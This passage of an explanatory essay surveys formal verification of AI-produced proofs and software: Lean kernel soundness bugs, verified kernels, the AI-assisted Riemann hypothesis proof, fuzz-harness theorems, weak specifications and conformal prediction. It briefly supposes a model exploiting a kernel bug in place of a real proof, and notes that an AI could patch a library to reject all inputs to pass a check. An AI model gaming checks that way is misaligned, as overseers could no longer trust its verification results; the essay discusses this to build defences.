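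One involved the kernel's record of which expressions it had already found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, the record also treated a and c as equal. But the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so it might have failed to match a with c if it had compared them directly. Its answer depended on which comparisons it had made before, and a crafted input turned this inconsistency into a proof of False. Nanoda rejected the resulting exploits.

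Another bug let a proof extract data from a different proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so if one contained the number 0 and the other the number 1, extracting them would prove that 0 equals 1. The kernel has a rule to prevent this, but for some unusual expressions it skipped the rule when it should have reported an error. Nanoda accepted this bogus proof too.

The last route went through Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so it can free unused objects. An attacker could overflow this 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the resulting corruption led to a proof of False in the official kernel. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

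*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes another runtime bug, which Ilunga and his colleagues at the security company Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6. A function for cutting up text misbehaved when given an extremely large position. They used this bug to make Lean's editor show blue check marks beside a “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, although the kernel had no soundness bug in this case. The trusted base also includes the library that Lean uses to calculate with very large numbers. Lean now requires a recent version of that library because bugs in older versions could have led to unsound results.

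These attacks came from people looking for bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. The worry about such exploits is still reasonable for long proofs that nobody will read, since a model told to prove something very hard might find a kernel bug sooner than a proof.

### Kernels that come with a proof

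Breitner works for the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. He wanted a checker that could not accept a false proof, and first tried to build one that would justify each of its steps in set theory, so that every accepted proof would come with its own guarantee. The prototype handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

He then turned to a kernel with a single proof that covers every input. Network verifiers are meant to give this kind of guarantee for neural networks, but it is far easier to get for a checker, because a checker is a much smaller program with an exact specification. De Moura announced the result, called con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* in October 2026. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

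The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type corresponds to an element of the set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False. Con-leche uses 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

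The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, but a bug in that kernel would undermine the proof only if the proof happened to exploit it, and other kernels can check the proof too. A more practical concern is a fault in Lean's compiler, which translates con-leche into machine code, or in the runtime that the machine code uses. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, and he used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's.

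Lean now ships with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean alongside the official kernel, and one command runs them all. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting proofs to outside kernels won't scale much further. One existing project has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the Collatz affair exposed a flaw in Lean's design, which is that its kernel contains too much (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). Set theory and simple type theory (the basis of Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light) start from a few principles, and users construct inductive types and recursive functions from them. This is tedious, but a mistake in such a construction can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks the construction like any other proof.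 Lean instead builds inductive types into the kernel, where a mistake can make false theorems provable.

Paulson also considers stored proof terms unnecessary. In a design that Robin Milner introduced half a century ago, a theorem is an object that only the rules of inference can create. The programming language enforces this restriction, so the object's existence shows that someone derived the theorem, and the system can discard the steps. Paulson compares proof terms to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that won't start when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

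De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but defends the opposite view. The attack needed two distinct bugs to get past both kernels, so the second kernel did make it harder, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. He also argues that soundness can't depend on trusting the code that builds a proof, because malicious code can alter files or memory. The kernel needs to run in its own process and check the proof as data, which requires a proof term. This is a strong argument when the proof comes from an untrusted AI. Milner's design protects against mistakes in the code that builds proofs, but if that code can corrupt the memory it shares with the kernel, it can forge a theorem.

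The August bugs give each side some support. Nanoda caught several flaws in the official kernel, though only in exploits researchers built as tests, and it missed one. Lean's developers have moved towards Paulson's position on kernel size, and are simplifying Lean's logic and working on smaller kernels. Breitner has also written a tool that constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the right rules, much as Paulson recommends. Breitner maintains that the theory of nested types was always plausible and that the danger lay in complicated bookkeeping. That doesn't really answer Paulson, because mistakes in that bookkeeping could not have produced a false theorem if it had been outside the kernel.

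Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The first major test of the verified kernels came five weeks after their release. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version for a larger family of functions.

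Alpöge published 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code, but no paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A referee reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by going through Buzzard's four questions:

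- Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted before the proof existed.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and all of them obtained the same exported proof.
- Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.
- Several kernels accepted the exported proof, among them the official one, con-leche, con-ron and others that outside developers had written in various programming languages. The export contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with the checking.

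In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so the same family of models helped to write the proof and to test it. But the results came from the compiler and the kernels, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the runs.

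On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Comparator took five hours to check it with six kernels, and all six accepted it. They were the official kernel, a hardened version of it and the four others that ship with Lean. Rubinstein had to run comparator without its sandbox, which the university's computers don't allow, but Andrew Sutherland at MIT got the same result with the sandbox on.

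Torres also describes Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which Ravi Vakil posted on the same day as Alpöge's release. A person had written it in ordinary mathematical prose, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. By contrast, mathematicians knew that Alpöge's proof was correct before they understood it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had grown to 265 pages by 22 November, and its argument still depended on thirteen hypotheses stated without proof.

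Anyone who accepts these checks still has to trust that the processors worked correctly, that the compilers didn't make every kernel wrong in the same way, and that Comparator compared the statements properly. A hardware fault is a poor explanation for identical results on dozens of machines. The proof that con-leche is sound also assumes that a certain form of set theory is consistent, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself.

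In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) clarify how much Lean assumes. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory with an extra axiom is consistent. The axiom asserts that there are infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size. Bresolin and Mamino show that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language that covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

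For some theorems, a proof in this set theory guarantees truth as long as the set theory is consistent. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some numbers a, b, c and n would violate it. Arithmetic within the set theory would confirm the counterexample, so the set theory would prove both the theorem and its negation. The theorem is therefore true if the set theory is consistent. The same reasoning would apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation never finds a violation for any whole number. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent set theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so any proof that it is consistent must use assumptions that go beyond it.

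## Whether the formal specification says what was meant

A valid proof is of little use if the formal statement doesn't mean what people intended. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but most programs and many theorems have no vetted statement, so somebody has to write one. How easily they get it wrong depends on how much human intent the statement has to capture. "This program never crashes" means nearly the same thing for every program. A file format usually has a published standard that describes the intended behaviour in prose. Someone who asks for a new program may have written only a sentence or two about what it should do.

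### Turning crash tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They avoided writing specifications by reusing the libraries' fuzz tests. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. To fuzz a library, developers write a small program called a fuzz harness, which takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library's functions.

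Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how a harness became a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It also inserts checks that make the program crash when it misuses memory, instead of carrying on with corrupted data.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem. The theorem states that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB.
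3. Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The fourth step makes cheating possible, because a program patched to reject every input could not crash. The project therefore penalised patches and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. It also logged and audited every patch.

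Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which only appear on inputs of tens of megabytes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

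EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took experts 20 person-years. But the seL4 proof shows that, on every input, the code does exactly what a detailed specification requires, as Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026) points out. A theorem made from a fuzz harness shows only that the harness runs without failing.

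The theorems assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, and they depend on the models of RISC-V and Linux being accurate. If Claude had to patch a library, the theorem covers only the patched version, not the copies people have already installed. The theorems also apply only to RISC-V machine code, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security companies Zellic and V12 believe is the first published proof of this kind for a Linux program on x86. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but with more effort the restriction to RISC-V could in principle be removed.

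### What one harness covers

A more basic limit is that a proof about a harness covers only the series of calls the harness makes. Developers write harnesses to feed bytes into a library efficiently, and in a typical harness that series is fixed.

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads a stream of data in chunks. If a caller asks for more bytes than are left, the library should return only what is left, but it mistakenly limits the request to the total size of the stream. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. The mistake has no effect on the first read, when the amount left equals the total size, so the proof that the harness never crashes is valid. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, only 24 bytes are left for the second read, and the library copies another 16 from beyond the end.

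Lim and colleagues invented this library, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 real ones have such a bug. They propose replacing the fuzz harness with a "verification harness", which treats its input as a list of function calls and their arguments. It skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a stream that is already closed. The possible inputs then represent all the legitimate ways of using the library and no others, so a proof that this harness never crashes would cover every program that uses the library properly.

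AI agents wrote verification harnesses for 29 libraries. The harnesses were checked by hand and released as challenges for others to prove. The proofs will be harder, because they have to cover call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. The harness also has to encode the library's rules, which the agents inferred from its code and documentation. Whether those rules are right depends on what people intended. If the documentation doesn't mention repeated reads, an agent might conclude from the buggy code that they aren't allowed. The harness would then skip them, and the proof would succeed despite the bug.

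Announcements of verified software often leave out how much of it the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes a tester who ran a Lean-verified program 105 million times. The verified application code had no memory errors, and both bugs found were outside the part that the proofs covered. In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. (These "chips" are components of the system, not hardware.) *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) later explained that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

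A program can also run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect. Language models can search for such bugs, but to prove that none exist, someone must first make the rules explicit.

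### Published standards and existing programs

Some fuzz harnesses test for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and fail if the output differs from the original input. Proving that the harness never fails shows that the library always recovers the original data. But a library that returned its input unchanged, without compressing it, would also pass.

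A formal specification is easier to check when anyone can compare it with a published standard. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib compression format. Much of the standard is easy to turn into logic. For example, the first two bytes of a file, read as a single number, must be a multiple of 31, and the file must end with a checksum of the original data. People had agreed on these rules decades earlier, so the formal version only has to match the public document.

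A standard covers only what its writers chose to include. RFC 1950 defines which files are valid and what they decompress to, but it doesn't require them to be small. The format allows uncompressed data, so a program that only added a header and a checksum could conform without compressing anything.

Many programs have no standard. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice "Python" means whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. They had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython.

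The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe how ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. A crash is a fault even if CPython's behavior defines Python. A strange but harmless result is harder to classify, because a faithful copy of CPython reproduces it and only a person can decide whether anyone wanted it.

In a project by Anthropic and Theorem, Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The proof shows that the interpreter matches CPython only if that description is right, so the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases and differed for about 850 programs. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases. The test gives statistical evidence that the interpreters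 agree on programs like those generated, and the proof does not strengthen that evidence.

Without such tests, a model may describe a different program from the one it was given. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which Claude had to write a formal specification of etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check on its form but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading models tested, specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

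The problem largely disappears when a system translates or copies something that is already formal. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that automatically generated a correctness specification for each of 1,276 translations into Lean. A translation is correct if it matches the original, so nobody had to decide what "correct" meant in each case. Any mistakes in the original carry over, as they do with the exact copies of the ACAS Xu tables.

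### A user's own request

Suppose a user asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a good specification would be:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures r in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= r
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, the first that the result is in the list and the second that nothing in the list is larger. Both are necessary, because for the list [5, 3, 7] the first alone would allow 3 and the second alone would allow 100. The user mentioned neither postcondition, nor what should happen if the list is empty.

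Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use the same task to show how little the word "verified" can mean when a language model writes both the program and its specification. They distinguish three properties, which they call surfaces:

- *Acceptance* (surface A) means that the verifier accepts the program.
- *Binding* (surface B) means that at least one of the program's postconditions refers to a condition defined in a separate specification file.
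- *Fidelity* (surface C) means that the specification captures what the user asked for.

In the first example, the specification file contains a good definition of the maximum, called `MaxCorrect`, but the program has no postcondition. Dafny accepts the program because there is no claim about its result to prove. In the second example, the postcondition does refer to `MaxCorrect`, but the definition only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore passes both the verifier and the binding check.

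To find out how often this happens, they reproduced a published method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that has since been superseded. They tested the method on three sets of short programming problems, making ten attempts at each problem.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs bound to a named specification |
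|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The 1.9% figure for HumanEval overstates the problem. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice x", can be meaningful and still fail the binding check, while a named condition that is always true passes. The 5.3% figure is more informative, because the other 94.7% of accepted programs had no postcondition of any kind. Dafny had proved some things about those programs, such as that they always finish, but nothing about whether their answers were right.

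The prompt is probably the cause. The published method shows the model an example with no postcondition, followed by a list of test cases, and the model copied this pattern. Dafny assumes that the test cases hold when it verifies the program and checks them only when the program runs. The result therefore mainly shows that acceptance rate is a poor measure of such a method. A different prompt might have led the same model to write many more postconditions.

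### When a program meets the wrong specification

Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, in which one agent writes the specification, another writes the program and a third tries to prove that they match. The system rejects any component that isn't bound to a named condition. On 208 problems in the programming language Rust, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a program with every component verified. Of these, 124 (11.5%) failed tests withheld from the system. On a harder set of 687 problems, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed the withheld tests.

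An incomplete specification is the obvious explanation for the failures, but Vempaty and colleagues mention others. The system writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Rust, so the translation could introduce errors, and some of the tests could be wrong. The researchers did not measure how many failures had each cause.

The tests can also miss a bad specification, because a correct program can meet a specification that incorrect programs would also meet. On the harder set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked whether the programs' preconditions matched the intended ones, and whether their postconditions accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Of these programs, 535 (41%) passed the specification checks. That is 7.8% of all attempts, compared with a previously published 5.5% for GPT-5.5, although the two systems had different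 budgets and procedures. In these experiments, writing a correct specification was a bigger obstacle than writing a correct program.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, found the same weakness in the benchmarks that researchers use to judge such specifications. They call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. Both properties can have certificates:

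- The certificate for a weak specification is a second program that meets it, along with an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Anyone can run both programs to confirm the difference.
- The certificate for a strong specification is a proof that any two outputs it allows for the same input must be equal. Dafny checks this using only the specification, without looking at the program's code.

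One benchmark included a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification was labelled strong, but the only postcondition was that the answer is at least 0. Silva and colleagues' tool replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it, even though the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

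Silva and colleagues certified the specifications of 3,910 programs and found that 3,323 (85%) were weak. Their results contradicted 16% of the benchmarks' labels. In one group of programs, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

Weakness in this sense isn't always a fault. If a user asks for any route between two towns that avoids motorways, several answers are acceptable, so the right specification is weak. A strong specification can also be wrong. "The result is the smallest number in the list" allows exactly one output but is no use to someone who wanted the largest. The certificates establish how many outputs a specification allows, but a person still has to judge whether that number suits the task.

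Experts make these mistakes too. IronFleet, a distributed system that researchers verified in Dafny, carries out each request exactly once even if a client sends it several times, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues describe how other researchers disabled this feature with a small patch, and the system still passed verification.

### Testing a specification

One remedy is to run the specification. Post2Exe, a tool Vempaty and colleagues used for their check, turns a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. It then runs this program on known right and wrong answers. For the input [5, 3, 7], the condition "the result is at least 0" accepts the right answer, 7, but it also accepts 0, which is wrong, so the tool flags the condition as too weak.

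Testing a specification has the same limits as testing a program, since a specification that passes may still be wrong about a case nobody included, such as a list of negative numbers. But an error in the specification of a short program is often easier to find than an error in the program, because a specification that leaves out a requirement tends to accept many wrong answers. The tests also have to come from somewhere other than the model that wrote the specification, because a model that misread the request may misread it again when it writes the tests.

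Another remedy is to turn the specification into questions that the user can answer. Few users can read Dafny, but the certificate for the ladder program amounts to a question: if the only rung is at height 463 and each step can be at most 1, is it acceptable to add no rungs? If the user answers no, the specification is too weak. Users can also judge preconditions this way, for example by saying whether the program will ever receive an empty list. The answers settle only the cases the user is asked about, so a good tool would choose inputs on which two plausible readings of the request differ.

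A language model could answer such questions for the user, but this is less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which some model-written specifications for Rust programs accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

### Theorems that are false and theorems that are too weak

A formal statement can fail to say what was meant even in mathematics, where terms already have exact definitions. In the Xena Project post, Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample.

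Trying to find a proof exposes this kind of mistake, but not one that makes the theorem weaker. Suppose the theorem had restricted a, b and c to odd numbers. The sum of two odd numbers is even, so it can't equal an odd number, and the theorem would have a one-line proof. The kernel would accept it, and someone who read only the theorem's name would think Lean had verified one of the most famous results in mathematics.

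Models that translate mathematics into Lean, a task called autoformalisation, make mistakes of this second kind. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark that includes deliberately wrong steps. One of these steps is "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model Kimina translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A checker that translated a written argument step by step and proved each translation would have accepted the wrong step.

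Every specially trained model in that benchmark silently corrected some errors in this way, and the models best at translating correct statements did it most. This makes some sense, because a model that has learned to produce sensible, provable theorems tends to produce one even when the original is wrong. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

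A person who knows Lean can usually check a short statement by reading it. But a statement's meaning depends on all the definitions it uses, and Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions for some important problems. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Buzzard also discusses the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. In his view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

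That evidence helps detect only some errors. If the code defined the wrong group in place of one of the sporadic groups, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition were so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true, and a proof would not reveal the problem. The same would happen if the definition of a simple group left out some groups the theorem should cover.

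### Papers with Lean code attached

Buzzard found that, in OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, the Lean code for around 38 of the results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it released the papers before some of the formal proofs were complete.

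His figures for the whole release don't quite match. He says that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but he also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, or 40% of 722. The first figure may be a count of papers and the second a count of theorems. With either figure, the code omits the main theorem in about one case in eight.

Even when the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, the proof in the paper may be wrong. Lean checks the proof in the code, which can differ from the written proof or fill a gap in it. Suppose a paper contains a sign error that the Lean proof avoids. The theorem is true and the formal proof is correct, but a reader who follows the paper will get stuck at the error, and anyone who reuses that step elsewhere may get a false result. OpenAI has retracted three of its papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

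A mistake in the written proof is therefore not a reason to doubt the formal theorem. To dispute the theorem, a critic would have to show that its statement or one of its definitions is wrong, or that something in the trusted base failed. But to certify the written proof, someone has to compare it with the code step by step, and the kernel's check doesn't help with that.

### Claims in ordinary language

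News reports, essays and answers to everyday questions rarely use terms with exact definitions. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed attempts to apply formal methods to fact-checking, covering 121 works published up to the end of August 2026. They argue that an automated fact-checker should provide a "warrant" with its verdict, a form of certificate that would record what the system guarantees and on what grounds, including which document settled the question.

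Kekatos and colleagues divide the work of professional fact-checkers into nine stages, from monitoring public debate to correcting a published verdict. In one stage, fact-checkers put the claim into a form that people can check. Kekatos and colleagues found no work that formally specifies this stage. Existing systems often rewrite a claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name, but this leaves open which period, population, measure and version of the data the claim refers to.

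The claim that unemployment has fallen since an election could refer to the unemployment rate or to the number of unemployed people. If the workforce grew from 30 million to 32 million in that time while the rate fell from 5.0% to 4.8%, the number of unemployed people rose from 1.5 million to 1.536 million. The claim would then be true of the rate but false of the number. Once someone has chosen a meaning, a proof assistant could certify the arithmetic, but no proof can show which meaning the speaker intended. The sentence about Donald Trump, climate change and Brexit poses the same problem, because a translation into logic has to pick one of its two readings.

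Kekatos and colleagues suggest autoformalisation as one way to put claims into checkable form. Its record in mathematics is not encouraging, and news claims are likely to be harder because they often have no single right translation to compare the result with. A more modest approach would be to publish the chosen reading beside the verdict, so that readers could disagree with the reading without redoing the check.

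Automated systems commonly include two other stages, matching a claim with one already checked and justifying the verdict, but neither has a stated criterion of correctness. For justification, Kekatos and colleagues propose that the evidence should logically entail the explanation. This would catch an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't follow from the documents, though not a false document. Human fact-checkers face the same limit, since they mostly compare a claim with sources they accept rather than directly with the world. Their professional code deals with this by regulating the process more than the verdict. Under the code, for example, fact-checkers should describe their sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate" the check.

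The survey also found no formal specification for correcting a verdict after publication. If a statistics office revises its unemployment figures, a correct verdict based on the old figures may become wrong, even though every step of its justification is still valid. Logicians have studied for four decades how to revise a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it, but Kekatos and colleagues found nobody who had applied this work to a collection of published fact-checks. Their search was not exhaustive, so they may have missed relevant work.

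## Statistical guarantees from labelled examples

Nobody can write a formal specification for most claims in ordinary language, but people can often tell whether an answer is right. If they label enough answers, statistical methods can bound how often a system will err on similar questions. The guarantee holds only on average, but it applies to any system, however large or opaque, whose outputs people can label.

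### What testing alone can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a certain value of p would make this chance less than 5%, a clean run lets us reject that value with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. A hundred trials without a failure show that the failure rate is at most about 3%. Showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million trials, and a single failure raises that number to about 4.7 million. If a person needs one minute to check each output, three million outputs take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

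Trials take much less work when a program can check the outputs, but no program can do this reliably when the output is a biography or medical advice.

Testing also only measures a system's failure rate. If a model gets 30% of questions wrong, further tests will confirm that rate but not lower it. With conformal prediction, the user chooses an error rate, and the method makes the system more cautious until it meets that rate.

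### How conformal prediction chooses a threshold

The method needs a system with an adjustable level of caution. A language model, for example, could leave out every statement whose confidence falls below a threshold, and raising the threshold would make it more cautious. The labelled examples form the calibration set. Each example gets a score, which is the lowest level of caution at which the system's output is right and stays right at every higher level, so easy questions have low scores.

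To allow an error rate of α, the method sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and sets the level of caution to the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new question has a score too, although nobody knows it, and the system answers correctly if that score is no higher than the chosen level.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then the new question's score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions when it is sorted with the n others from lowest to highest (leaving ties aside). It is no higher than the chosen level exactly when it lands in one of the first k positions, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. The argument needs only exchangeability, which holds if all the questions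 are random draws from the same pool. It doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its confidence scores are any good.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The system uses the 90th lowest score, and a new question's score falls at or below it with probability 90/100.

With 9 examples and a target error rate of 5%, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only 9 scores. The new question has a one-in-ten chance of being the hardest of the ten, so even the highest calibration score would allow errors 10% of the time. The system can meet the target only by never claiming anything. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 examples. In general, α must be at least 1/(n + 1), so an error rate of one in a million requires almost a million examples.

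Nineteen examples are enough because the conformal guarantee is weaker than the one from the 3/n rule, which requires about 60 clean trials to establish a failure rate of at most 5%. The conformal guarantee averages over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, as well as over new questions. A developer draws only one set and keeps using the resulting threshold, whose true error rate may be above or below the target. With 99 independent examples and a 10% target, that error rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets.

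### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this method to open-ended text. Their version, called conformal factuality, has four steps:

1. A language model answers the question, and a second prompt splits the answer into small claims.
2. The system measures its confidence in each claim. In the most successful version, the model answers the same question five more times, and the system counts how many of those answers support the claim.
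3. The system deletes every claim whose support is below the threshold.
4. The model merges the remaining claims into a new answer.

To calibrate the threshold, people label every claim in n other answers as correct or incorrect. The score of each answer is the lowest threshold that removes all its incorrect claims. Applying the rank formula to these scores gives the threshold. With probability at least 1 − α, *all* the claims that remain in a new answer are correct.

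One of their examples is a biography of the Japanese actor Katsunosuke Hori written by GPT-4, a long-superseded model. The table lists some of the biography's claims, but the support counts are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Support, out of five |
|---|---|
| Hori is a Japanese actor and voice actor | 5 |
| He is known for his work in anime and video games | 5 |
| He was born in Tokyo | 3 |
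| He was born on 28 November 1941 | 2 |
| He was the Japanese voice of Gandalf | 1 |

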